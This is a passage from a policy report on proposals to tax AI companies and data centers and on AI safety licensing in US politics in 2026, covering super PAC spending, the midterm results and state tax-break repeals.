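Some progressive groups and politicians support the kind of spending that an AI tax could fund, but that doesn't commit them to the tax. The Working Families Party, a small party that tries to pull Democrats to the left, announced a jobs program in April 2026 in response to fears about AI. It would put people in union jobs and guarantee low-cost health care and child care. The party would pay for it by raising taxes on the rich, according to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026), whereas Casar wants to use a token tax to create jobs. More than two dozen Democratic candidates and officeholders backed the party's plan.

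### Politicians who cross the lines

Senator Josh Hawley is the clearest Republican exception. He called the push to tax AI companies "not bad" and wrote the bill with Blumenthal that would require frontier developers to take part in federal testing. Among Democrats, Casar sponsors a token tax and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders wrote the ban with him and proposed the one-time tax paid in stock. Warner's bills are milder on both taxes and safety. They would end a tax break for data centers and give the National Security Agency early access to frontier models.

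All four want to tax the industry or at least consider taxing it, and they want the government to check or forbid some models. But they treat the two as separate matters, and Congress could act on either without the other.

Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman from Manhattan, is also in this group. He co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. In April 2026, while running for Congress, he proposed an "AI dividend," a tax plan that would move money from large AI companies to workers their products displace, as Mother Jones reported.

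Republicans who want AI safety rules but reject an AI tax are hard to document. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, kept defending his AI transparency bill after the White House pressured him to drop it. He campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his June race for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). His bill was a disclosure measure, and he has no known position on taxing AI. Senator Rounds opposes a tax, but that doesn't show what testing rules he would accept.

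Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, published Sexton's memo calling for a mandatory check of powerful models before release. According to Mother Jones, it has also resisted efforts to limit data center construction. These positions are consistent if the concern is what models can do rather than where data centers are built.

A scorecard of Congress suggests that such combinations are common. Newsweek rated every member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. Republicans and Democrats had similar average scores on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Similar averages can hide wide disagreement within each party, and the single score for "regulation" combines disclosure laws with much stricter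 ones. Still, party seems a poor guide to a legislator's views on AI safety.

### What the AI companies accept

Anthropic's leaders have publicly accepted some version of both policies, namely Amodei's 3 percent revenue tax and a government power to block dangerous models, but not a general license.

OpenAI has been less specific about taxes. In April 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund that would give all Americans a share in the growth from AI, according to Mother Jones. The government could finance such a fund with a tax, but it could also borrow the money or accept donated shares, so supporting the fund does not mean supporting a tax, let alone Sanders's tax in stock.

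Google and Meta are on the Senate committee's list and opposed California's SB 1047, which puts them closer to the preemption coalition than Anthropic is. This doesn't show what they think of a federal license that would spare them fifty sets of state rules.

### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. It spends through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans.

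Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, runs it. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network. Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money.

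*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit Public First Action from spending its gift on elections. But the gift can still pay for other work, which frees up the nonprofit's remaining money for elections. By Koltai's account, Public First Action passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. Carson said in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) that he had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic's first $20 million arrived. If so, he could have funded the full $24 million without Anthropic. Outsiders can't check, since a nonprofit of this kind doesn't have to disclose its donors.

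AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which used a tracker run by the writer Molly White. This was a record for the industry, but it equals less than 1 percent of the more than $11 billion spent on political advertising in the cycle.

"Pro-safety" groups had outspent "pro-innovation" groups by late June, nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to figures in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Leading the Future had raised more but spent it more slowly.

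Leading the Future's stated aim is a national framework for regulation, and Public First's is stronger safety rules. Neither network was created to fight over taxes. Casar's token tax bill appeared only in the summer of 2026, after most of the money had gone into the primaries. So far donors have had little reason to spend money opposing an AI tax, but Leading the Future might well do so if Congress came close to passing one.

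### The Bores race

According to Sledge's analysis of federal records, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) to support or oppose Bores. Bores was running in the June 23 Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, which covers much of Manhattan.

Leading the Future had made him its top target because of the RAISE Act, months before he proposed an AI tax. Brown and colleagues reported that the group had fought his original bill but accepted the weaker version the governor signed. It kept attacking him anyway. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such attacks are partly meant to show other politicians what happens to someone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input.

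One of its advertisements attacked Bores for his old job at Palantir, a data analysis company that works with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said. CNN's Wright pointed out that Leading the Future's backers include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Bores said he had left the company over its immigration work.

Public First then came to Bores's defense. The totals vary with the groups each reporter counts. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, while Rogelberg reports that all pro-safety super PACs together spent $19 million supporting him. More than $40 million in outside money went into the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. That total includes money for other candidates, such as the $10 million that former New York mayor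 Michael Bloomberg gave to support Micah Lasher.

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote and Bores finished second. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. Before the vote, Carson said of Lasher, "He's very good on AI issues too," and added, "We win either way." On election night Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't take cues from either.

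Voters in the district therefore chose between two supporters of the same disclosure law, so the result can't show whether they wanted stricter rules. It also can't show much about Leading the Future's power to punish candidates, because Lasher was the favorite and had a billionaire's help. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous, and that he lost by a few thousand votes. The millions that Public First spent supporting Bores must explain some of that rise, so the attacks may have helped him less than Calvin suggests.

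The race is also a poor test of an AI tax, because Bores's dividend plan played little visible part in the campaign against him. His opponents mainly accused him of being a pawn of Anthropic.

### What the advertisements were about

AI super PACs often avoided mentioning AI. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks both changed their message to suit the audience. Leading the Future's Democratic arm said Ben McAdams, a candidate in Utah, had "fought back against MAGA," while its Republican arm promoted Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior." Public First's two arms likewise praised a Republican and a Democrat in Texas in opposite terms.

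The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on a pro-Gober advertisement before the March primary. Gober won the nomination. The advertisement's closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China." In the Illinois primaries the same month, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs promised to resist Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries, according to Fortune (2026). Voters who liked these messages were not thereby endorsing light regulation, and the same applies to Public First's messages and licensing.

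Candidates who attacked the industry did so more openly. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, searched political advertising from July 1 to October 30, 2026, and found messages about "tech accountability" in 136 federal and gubernatorial races (*The AI Election*, 2026). Democratic campaigns used these messages more than four times as often as Republican ones. The group found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024, but it has an interest in showing a surge.

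Its definition is very broad. Search terms included "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," and none of them was specific to AI licensing or taxes. The most common messages tied technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Warnings about AI's dangers were among the less common messages.

The campaign's only tax theme was tax breaks. In Ohio, the Democratic Senate candidate Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to data center companies. In Nebraska, an advertisement attacked Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting "tax giveaways" to Meta. These attacks were the closest the campaign came to an AI tax, since ending a tax break raises a company's tax bill. But it is much easier to tell voters that a company should lose a special favor than to defend a new tax that its customers might pay.

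Estimates of spending on these attacks differ. Tech Oversight cites a combined $60 million for ads mentioning tech accountability and AI, while Newsweek reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million against data centers. Even the lower figure is not far below what all the AI super PACs spent.

### The November results

Both networks became more cautious after the summer. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left, according to Stan. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

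Democrats won control of Congress on November 3 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The table gives the results of some of the closer races in which AI super PACs spent money, using Sataua's figures.

| Race | Spender | Amount | Candidate supported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and Building the Future | $4,801,981 | Darline Graham (R) | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
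| Nebraska, Senate | Public First's Republican arm | $274,485 | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future's Democratic arm | $259,574 | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida's 25th District | Public First's Republican arm | $857,426 | Scott Singer (R) | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future's Republican arm | $590,428 | Aaron Flint (R) | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |

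The AI industry spent more on South Carolina than on any other competitive race in November. American Mission shared the cost with Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, used the spending to attack her opponent, calling her "Data Center Darline." Public First described election night as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

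But most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. In Florida's 25th District, where the networks took opposite sides, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future won, even though Public First's arm spent more than three times as much on his opponent. A good year for Democrats explains these results more simply than voters' views of the two networks' policies. If voters had been choosing between those policies, Florida's result would count against safety rules and South Carolina's would count in favor of them.

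Newsweek gave the pattern more weight. It counted 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, and rated the records of 13 of them, or 87 percent, as favorable to AI. To know whether those records hurt them, one would also need to know what share of the Republicans who won had similar ones. If 80 percent of all House Republicans did, for example, about 12 of 15 chosen at random would have such records.

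Win rates can mislead in the other direction, by overstating a super PAC's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that AI donors used as a model, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White finds that AI super PACs also won the safe races, while most of their spending in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Giving to sure winners may still buy access to them afterward, which election results don't measure.

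The most direct votes on the industry were local. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. Voters who don't want a data center nearby may worry about electricity bills or water and have no opinion on whether a federal agency should test AI models. A few might oppose taxing data centers because they would rather keep them out than share the revenue.

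The 2026 contests show that a candidate can criticize the AI industry and win, as Fiefia did as a Republican in Utah. Leading the Future's early attacks on Bores were meant to make such wins less likely. The contests also show that tax breaks for data centers are a good target for candidates. But no major race pitted a supporter of licensing against an opponent, or offered voters a clear choice on a token tax.

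### Where each actor stands

The table includes only documented positions. Support for preemption is a position on state laws and doesn't imply a view on a federal license.

| Actor | AI tax | Safety licensing or a weaker rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei suggested 3% of AI revenue; the company didn't comment on the bills before Congress | Supports independent evaluation and a power to block |
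| OpenAI | Proposed a public wealth fund; didn't comment on the bills before Congress | Asked for licensing in 2023, opposed approval before release in 2025, and now supports federal evaluation without a power to block |
| Leading the Future | Not among its stated aims | Wants a light national framework that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Not among its stated aims | Wants stronger safeguards; no known demand for a license |
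| Americans for Tax Reform | Opposes foreign digital services taxes; no known statement on American AI taxes | Supports preemption |
| Americans for Prosperity | Unknown; not mentioned in the letters it signed | Supports preemption |
| Club for Growth | Unknown | On the Senate committee's list of supporters, probably of preemption |
| Consumer Federation of America | Unknown | Opposes the Great American AI Act; wants a federal floor |
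| Working Families Party | Would tax the rich; no specific AI tax in its jobs plan | Unknown |
| Hawley (R) | Called the push for a tax "not bad" | Wrote a mandatory testing bill without a power to refuse release |
| Casar (D) | Sponsors a token and revenue tax | Sponsors a ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI |
| Sanders (I) | Sponsors a one-time tax in stock | Sponsors the same ban and pause |
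| Warner (D) | Would end a tax break for data centers | Would give the NSA early access to frontier models |
| Rounds (R) | Opposes | Unknown |
| Bores (D) | Proposed an "AI dividend" | Co-wrote the RAISE Act |

The theory of instrument choice predicted that AI companies would resist taxes of any size. Amodei's suggestion of a tax doesn't fit that prediction, but he has given up nothing for it so far. Stronger evidence against the prediction would be a large AI company spending money to pass a tax that gave it nothing in return, and there is no sign that any has. Anthropic gave its $40 million to a group that works on safety rules.

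The prediction that business customers would oppose AI taxes is untested. The Senate committee's list shows that retailers and manufacturers have organized in opposition, but apparently not to a token tax. Weinberg of DuckDuckGo, who would pay a token tax as a customer, supports one.

Under the theory, large developers should be more willing than small ones to accept safety rules, but less willing as the regulator gains more freedom to refuse. The second prediction holds up fairly well. OpenAI accepts an evaluator that can't block a model, and Anthropic accepts a power to block but wants to limit it. The first prediction holds up less well. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many startups, does behave as small developers should under the theory. But Brockman, who helps run one of the largest AI companies, paid for a campaign against the co-author of a law that applies only to large developers,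 which is not how an incumbent who wants protection would behave.

The theory could still hold if Brockman fears a strict regulator more than new competitors, which is plausible because the leading companies already have an enormous head start in chips and staff. But then the usual account of regulatory capture, in which the biggest firms fund the push for rules, describes at most one of the two networks.

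Under Wilson's scheme, only one side of the licensing debate would be well organized, whether licensing burdened developers or protected them. In 2026 both sides were well organized and had tens of millions of dollars each, which is closer to what Wilson called interest group politics. AI taxes don't yet have two well-organized sides, though an earmark like Casar's could create them.

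## What has happened to proposals to tax AI?

Congress has not enacted a tax aimed at AI, and as of December 2026 no federal bill to create one was known to have received a hearing or a vote. States have gone further, mostly by ending or pausing tax breaks for data centers. In January 2026, President Trump put a tariff on some advanced chips, which he could do without congressional approval.

### Casar's tax on tokens and revenue

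Rep. Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026. According to the U.S. Congress record, it went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce and to Ways and Means, which writes tax law. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California cosponsored it from the start, and Ro Khanna of California joined two weeks later. All four are Democrats, and Republicans controlled the House. Casar's office says the American Federation of Teachers and AFSCME, a union of public employees, endorsed the bill.

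The tax, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, starts at 2 percent of the market value of the tokens a company processes or 3 percent of what it receives for AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is larger. Both rates rise by formula when unemployment exceeds 5 percent.

The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a percentage point above the headline rate. With headline unemployment at 4.4 percent, U-4 would be around 4.7 percent, so even a mild recession would probably raise the tax.

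Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services in a year and has no affiliated deals. It also serves free users and runs its models for its own engineers, so the tokens it processes are worth $12 billion. The token formula gives $240 million and the revenue formula gives $300 million, so the company owes the larger amount, $300 million. If it gave away much more and its tokens were worth $18 billion, it would owe $360 million under the token formula. The token formula produces the larger bill only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its taxable revenue.

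It therefore matters which tokens count. Casar's office says the tax falls on tokens that companies sell. If only those counted, the token formula would almost never matter, because 2 percent of a company's sales is always less than 3 percent.

Grants from the Work Protection Administration would have to create full-time jobs with health coverage similar to a federal employee's and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. If each job cost $80,000 a year, the $300 million would pay for 3,750 of them. The tax would begin applying to transactions a year after the bill became law, and the Treasury could suspend it in an extraordinary national emergency.

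### Wyden's tax on data centers

Wyden, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has the most developed plan, but he had not introduced it as a bill by late October. His August outline, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, 2026), would charge data center operators a "low single-digit" percentage of their gross receipts and remove several tax breaks for new data centers. In *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, Becker (2026) called the plan less aggressive than the national moratorium on data center construction that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want.

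Many of the largest operators use their data centers for their own AI services, so those data centers have no outside customers and no receipts to tax. Wyden's staff therefore propose estimating what such a data center should have earned. The estimate would include its yearly rent, wages and electricity, part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would owe tax on this estimate or its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

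For example, a company might run a data center entirely for its own chatbot. If the tax office counted $600 million of equipment and building costs and $250 million of running costs, then added a 20 percent margin, the estimated receipts would be $1.02 billion. At a 3 percent rate, the company would owe $30.6 million. The outline doesn't fix the rate or the margin. It suggests using this method for operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets, and for data centers that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services.

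Smaller operators would get a discount for equipment that predates the AI boom. If a fifth of a data center's assets were in service before 2024, its tax would fall by a fifth. The staff would exempt corporate IT departments and small local operators, but tax any data center in space that serves American customers. The staff hadn't decided how to treat data centers in other countries, the gap that the Tax Foundation criticized.

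Draft text followed on October 23. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft that would also deny data centers the research and development tax credit. Wyden's staff had asked the public in August how to spend the revenue, and by October he was presenting the tax as a way to fund help for workers.

He released a second draft bill the same day that would expand unemployment insurance and support workers displaced by AI while they retrain. Its cosponsors include Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Elizabeth Warren. The announcement names neither Schumer nor anyone else as a cosponsor of the tax that would pay for these benefits. Senators often wait for a finished bill before cosponsoring it, so this doesn't mean that they oppose the tax.

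### Sanders's tax in stock

Sanders introduced his stock tax, S. 4825, on June 18, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the same day, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require a company to pay tax by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 percent of it would then own 5 percent. The company would pay only once on the shares that existed when the tax first applied. If it later gave its employees 10 million new shares, it would owe the government another 10 million.

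The bill's targets include companies that develop or sell models trained with at least 10^25 operations, make AI chips, run AI data centers or build advanced robots, if they take in more than $200 million a year from these activities. Some companies would first have to split off their AI business, and the tax would then apply only to that business.

A seven-member commission would manage the shares and vote with them. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year on payments to the public or on services such as health care. If the fund held $1 trillion of stock, that would be $50 billion, or about $150 per American. But payments could not require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would mostly have to come from dividends, which unprofitable AI companies are unlikely to pay.

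This is the federal tax proposal most directly connected to safety. The commission would choose as many directors as its shares allowed, and those directors could put public safety ahead of profit without being sued. Half the votes would be enough to block a decision but not to pass one alone. The commission would also have to promote worker welfare, competition, environmental sustainability and the fund's finances, so how much it did for safety would depend on its members.

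Trump has also shown some interest in public ownership. In June 2026, he said he would soon meet with AI companies to discuss federal stakes in them, Roll Call reported. His administration had already taken about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly in exchange for grants Congress had approved earlier. The idea of the government owning shares in AI companies is therefore less partisan than Sanders's bill suggests, though a negotiated stake is very different from a tax that takes half of a company.

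### Other federal proposals

Warner's July bill, S. 5054, would stop data centers from using bonus depreciation. A company would still get its deductions, but later. On $1 billion of servers, deducting the full price in the first year saves $210 million in tax at the 21 percent corporate rate. Under the normal schedule, the company saves $42 million in the first year and the remaining $168 million over the next five. At 6 percent interest, the delay costs it about $20 million, or 2 percent of the price of the servers.

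Warner distinguishes his plan from an AI tax. His *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), which appears to be the same bill, would pay for retraining through a charge on AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly." Workers wouldn't have to prove that they had lost their jobs because of AI. The earmark is weak because the fund could spend money only to the extent that later spending laws allowed.

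Salinas introduced her electricity tax as H.R. 10102 in August. Warren is not known to have introduced a bill for the data center energy tax she proposed in May. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, was drafting a tax on AI companies' revenue in March, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). The rate would rise with revenue, and companies could not deduct the tax from their taxable income. Schatz also wanted to help state and local governments hire people who had lost their jobs. He planned a second bill that would trigger a government-wide response once unemployment had stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters. He is not known to have introduced either bill.

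No Republican is known to have sponsored any of these taxes, but Osmonbekov describes milder bills about AI and jobs that members of both parties have backed. Republican Senators Jim Banks and Jon Husted and Democratic Senators Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper want the federal government to better track layoffs in which AI plays a substantial part. In the House, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler proposed a tax credit for companies that train their workers to use AI. It would cover 30 percent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee each year.

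The House has also passed a bill to shield Americans from the energy costs of data centers. When Republicans tried to get it through the Senate in September, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it because he thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). He proposed his own version. The bill determines who bears those costs and raises no revenue. It burdens some of the same companies as the proposed taxes, but it got further than any of them.

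### State and city taxes on using AI

State proposals to tax AI itself have done no better than the federal ones. New York's *Assembly Bill A5429A* (2025) would add a 2 percent surcharge on the business income of certain corporations that use AI or data mining, or that have displaced more than a set number of workers with AI. An earlier version died in the previous session, and the current bill was in the Assembly's labor committee in December 2025.

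In a campaign plan for her US Senate run, the Democratic Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow called for a token tax on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships. Bores's "AI dividend" in New York was also a campaign proposal.

A few existing taxes apply to AI without mentioning it. Chicago taxes software that businesses and residents use over the internet, which probably includes many AI subscriptions. The city raised the rate to 11 percent in 2025 and raised it again for 2026. Maryland began charging a 3 percent sales tax on data and information technology services in July 2025. Legislators passed these measures to balance budgets, and the rate is the same whether or not a program contains AI. These taxes don't require a definition of a token or a robot, a difficulty that has slowed national governments, according to Bloomberg Government.

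Opponents have started to organize against state AI taxes before any state has passed one. In July 2025, members of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, adopted the Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which wrote the text, explains in *Taxing Bias* (2025) that the act would bar a state from adopting tax policies that unfairly disadvantage AI. The model bill has no force unless a legislature passes it, and a later legislature could repeal it.

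### Tax breaks for data centers

For years, states competed to attract data centers by exempting their equipment from sales tax. About 38 to 40 states still do (Robinson 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). Republican governors vetoed early attempts to end these exemptions, after Georgia's legislature voted to suspend its exemption in 2024 and Ohio's voted to repeal its own in 2025.

In 2026 some of these attempts succeeded. Arizona's budget froze its exemption through 2029, after public opposition to new projects made data centers the main topic of the legislative session (Priest 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). The Republican legislature and Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, agreed on the freeze. Washington State ended its exemption for replacement servers, a change that Governor Bob Ferguson's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Ferguson, a Democrat, has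 since proposed ending the state's last exemption for new data centers to raise more than $25 million a year. The legislature would have to approve that in its 2027 session.

Other states have come close. In June, both chambers of Pennsylvania's legislature, one controlled by each party, passed language to repeal an exemption that Amazon was already using, but no bill had reached the governor by mid-September. The exemption will cost the state close to $2 billion by 2031, according to *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (Direct Message News, 2026). Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, signed an executive order on data centers in September and signaled an end to the state's exemption (Sowers, *Maryland moves against data centers*, 2026).

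In June, Virginia instead approved a tax on data center electricity while keeping the industry's sales tax exemption (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). The tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years, with total collections capped at $600 million a year (Particle News, *Virginia Democrats strike deal to temporarily tax data center power*). The exemption saves the industry nearly $2 billion a year, more than three times the most it can owe under the new tax.

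A single data center could also save much more from a sales tax exemption than it would owe in electricity tax. One that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. If it held $3 billion of equipment and replaced it every five years, exemption from a 6 percent sales tax would save it an average of $36 million a year. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, still warned that the electricity tax could deter investment and jobs.

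Virginia's Democrats presented the tax as a way to settle a budget dispute within their party, which had forced the legislature to adjourn in March without a budget. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) interprets the deal as having the industry contribute to energy costs while preserving the incentive to build in the state. Neither account describes the tax as a response to AI's dangers or its effect on jobs.

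The same is true elsewhere. Ferguson said he wanted to protect affordable energy, taxpayers' money and the environment. In *States consider ending data center tax breaks*, Sowers (2026) attributes the changes to a growing backlash against data centers. Supporters of ending the tax breaks mostly describe them as a subsidy that very rich companies don't need, and some opponents of AI taxes agree. Leddy reported that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants governments to start by "nixing all the subsidies" because he expects the data centers to be built anyway.

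So far, legislatures have limited tax breaks more readily than they have created new taxes. No state is known to have enacted a tax on tokens, automation or AI revenue. Nobody has counted how many repeal bills failed, so their success rate is unknown. Most exemptions have survived, including the one in Texas, which costs more than $1 billion a year, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026).

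One likely reason for the difference is that Arizona and Virginia acted through their budgets. A state has to pass a budget, and ending an exemption helps balance it, while a separate bill to tax tokens can sit in committee indefinitely. A repeal also doesn't require a new tax office or definition of AI. The people who complain about a data center's noise or electricity use live nearby and vote in state elections.

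The theory of instrument choice predicted that legislators would pass taxes that voters hardly notice, such as the end of a tax break. Legislators did end tax breaks, but they talked about it publicly. Voters may still not notice that some of the cost could reach them. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reported that losing the exemptions could raise the cost of data centers by 7 percent or more, and their owners could pass part of that on to people who use AI, video streaming or online banking.

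### The chip tariff and the government's share of exports

The federal government has also arranged to collect money from AI chip sales without a new tax law. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips in China. In return, they got licenses to export chips that the government had been blocking. Nvidia told investors in the same month that the government had not yet issued a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

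Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025) cites the 15 percent fee as an example of how a tax on an AI input could work, but notes that the fee is technically an export control. The example is awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law bars the government from charging for export license applications.

In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, in China if the government received 25 percent. On January 14, 2026, he announced a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200. The tariff took effect the next day and gave the government a firmer legal basis for collecting the money. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but those bound for China have to pass through the United States for testing, so the government can tax them as imports when they arrive.

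Most of the American AI industry didn't have to pay the tariff, which exempted chips for data centers in the United States and chips for startups, research and government use. The importer of a $30,000 H200 would owe $7,500 if the chip was going on to China, but nothing if it was going to a data center in Texas. Trump also asked the Commerce Department to report by July 1, 2026 on the market for chips used in American data centers, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff.

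Trump presented the tariff as trade and security policy, and he had to, because he imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That law lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security after a Commerce Department investigation. He could not have used it to raise money for displaced workers. But the security argument didn't win over any legislators, because the law let Trump act without a vote in Congress.

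Nvidia also had an unusual reason to accept the charge, because the alternative was a ban rather than untaxed sales. If it sold a $30,000 chip in China and paid the government $7,500, it would keep $22,500 that it would otherwise have lost. The charge is closer to a license fee than to Casar's tax, which would give a company nothing in return. Critics objected that if the chips endangered national security, the government should not have let companies pay to export them.

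The tariff is therefore poor evidence that Congress would pass an AI tax if the tax's supporters talked more about China. A tax on American data centers could not rely on the same law, and it would fall on the companies that the tariff exempted. The tariff does suggest that a charge faces less resistance when foreign buyers bear much of it and the company that pays gets permission to sell something.

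### Europe's vote in 2017

The European Parliament faced a choice between rules and a tax years before ChatGPT. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, drafted a report on robots and the law. She suggested that governments consider making companies report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, and using this to calculate taxes and social security contributions. She also wanted governments to consider a basic income.

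On February 16, 2017, the Parliament adopted her resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, after removing those ideas. In the final text, it asked the European Commission to propose rules on who is liable when a robot causes harm, and to consider a European agency for robotics and AI and a register of advanced robots. Delvaux blamed the center-right, liberal and conservative groups for refusing to consider the possible effects on jobs.

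News reports described this as a rejection of a robot tax, which is fair but slightly too strong. The 396 votes were for the resolution as a whole, so they don't measure opposition to a tax, and Delvaux had proposed only that governments consider one. The resolution also wasn't binding. Still, the Parliament considered both the rules and the tax and kept only the rules. American legislators have rarely had to decide on both at once. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 and still has no robot tax.

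In 2017, South Korea reduced a tax deduction for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called the change the world's first robot tax, but like Arizona's 2026 freeze, it made a tax break less generous and created no new tax.

### The scorecard in December 2026

The federal bills will lapse unless the current Congress passes them before it ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Wyden would then be in line to lead the Finance Committee and could give his own tax a hearing. Trump could still veto the tax, and overriding him would take some Republican votes.

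The table gives the last confirmed step for each proposal.

| Proposal | Backers | Use of the money | Last confirmed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal bills and drafts** | | | |
| Token or revenue tax, H.R. 10044 | Casar, Foushee, Jacobs, Khanna (all D) | Public jobs program | Introduced August 6, 2026; sent to two committees |
| Tax paid in stock, S. 4825 | Sanders (I) | Payments to the public and services | Introduced June 18, 2026; sent to the Finance Committee |
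| Data center receipts tax and loss of tax breaks | Wyden (D) | Help for workers | Discussion draft, October 23, 2026 |
| End of bonus depreciation for data centers, S. 5054 | Warner (D) | Retraining | Introduced July 2026 |
| Data center electricity tax, H.R. 10102 | Salinas (D) | Public lands, housing, waste cleanup | Introduced August 2026 |
| Data center energy tax | Warren (D) | Health care, education, jobs | Proposed in an article, May 2026 |
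| AI revenue tax | Schatz (D) | State and local hiring | Being drafted, March 2026 |
| **States** | | | |
| New York surcharge on companies using AI | State legislators | Workforce programs, judging by its title | In an Assembly committee, December 2025 |
| Virginia data center electricity tax | Democratic legislature | State budget | Enacted June 2026, for two years |
| Arizona freeze on data center exemption | Republican legislature, Democratic governor | State budget | Enacted 2026, through 2029 |
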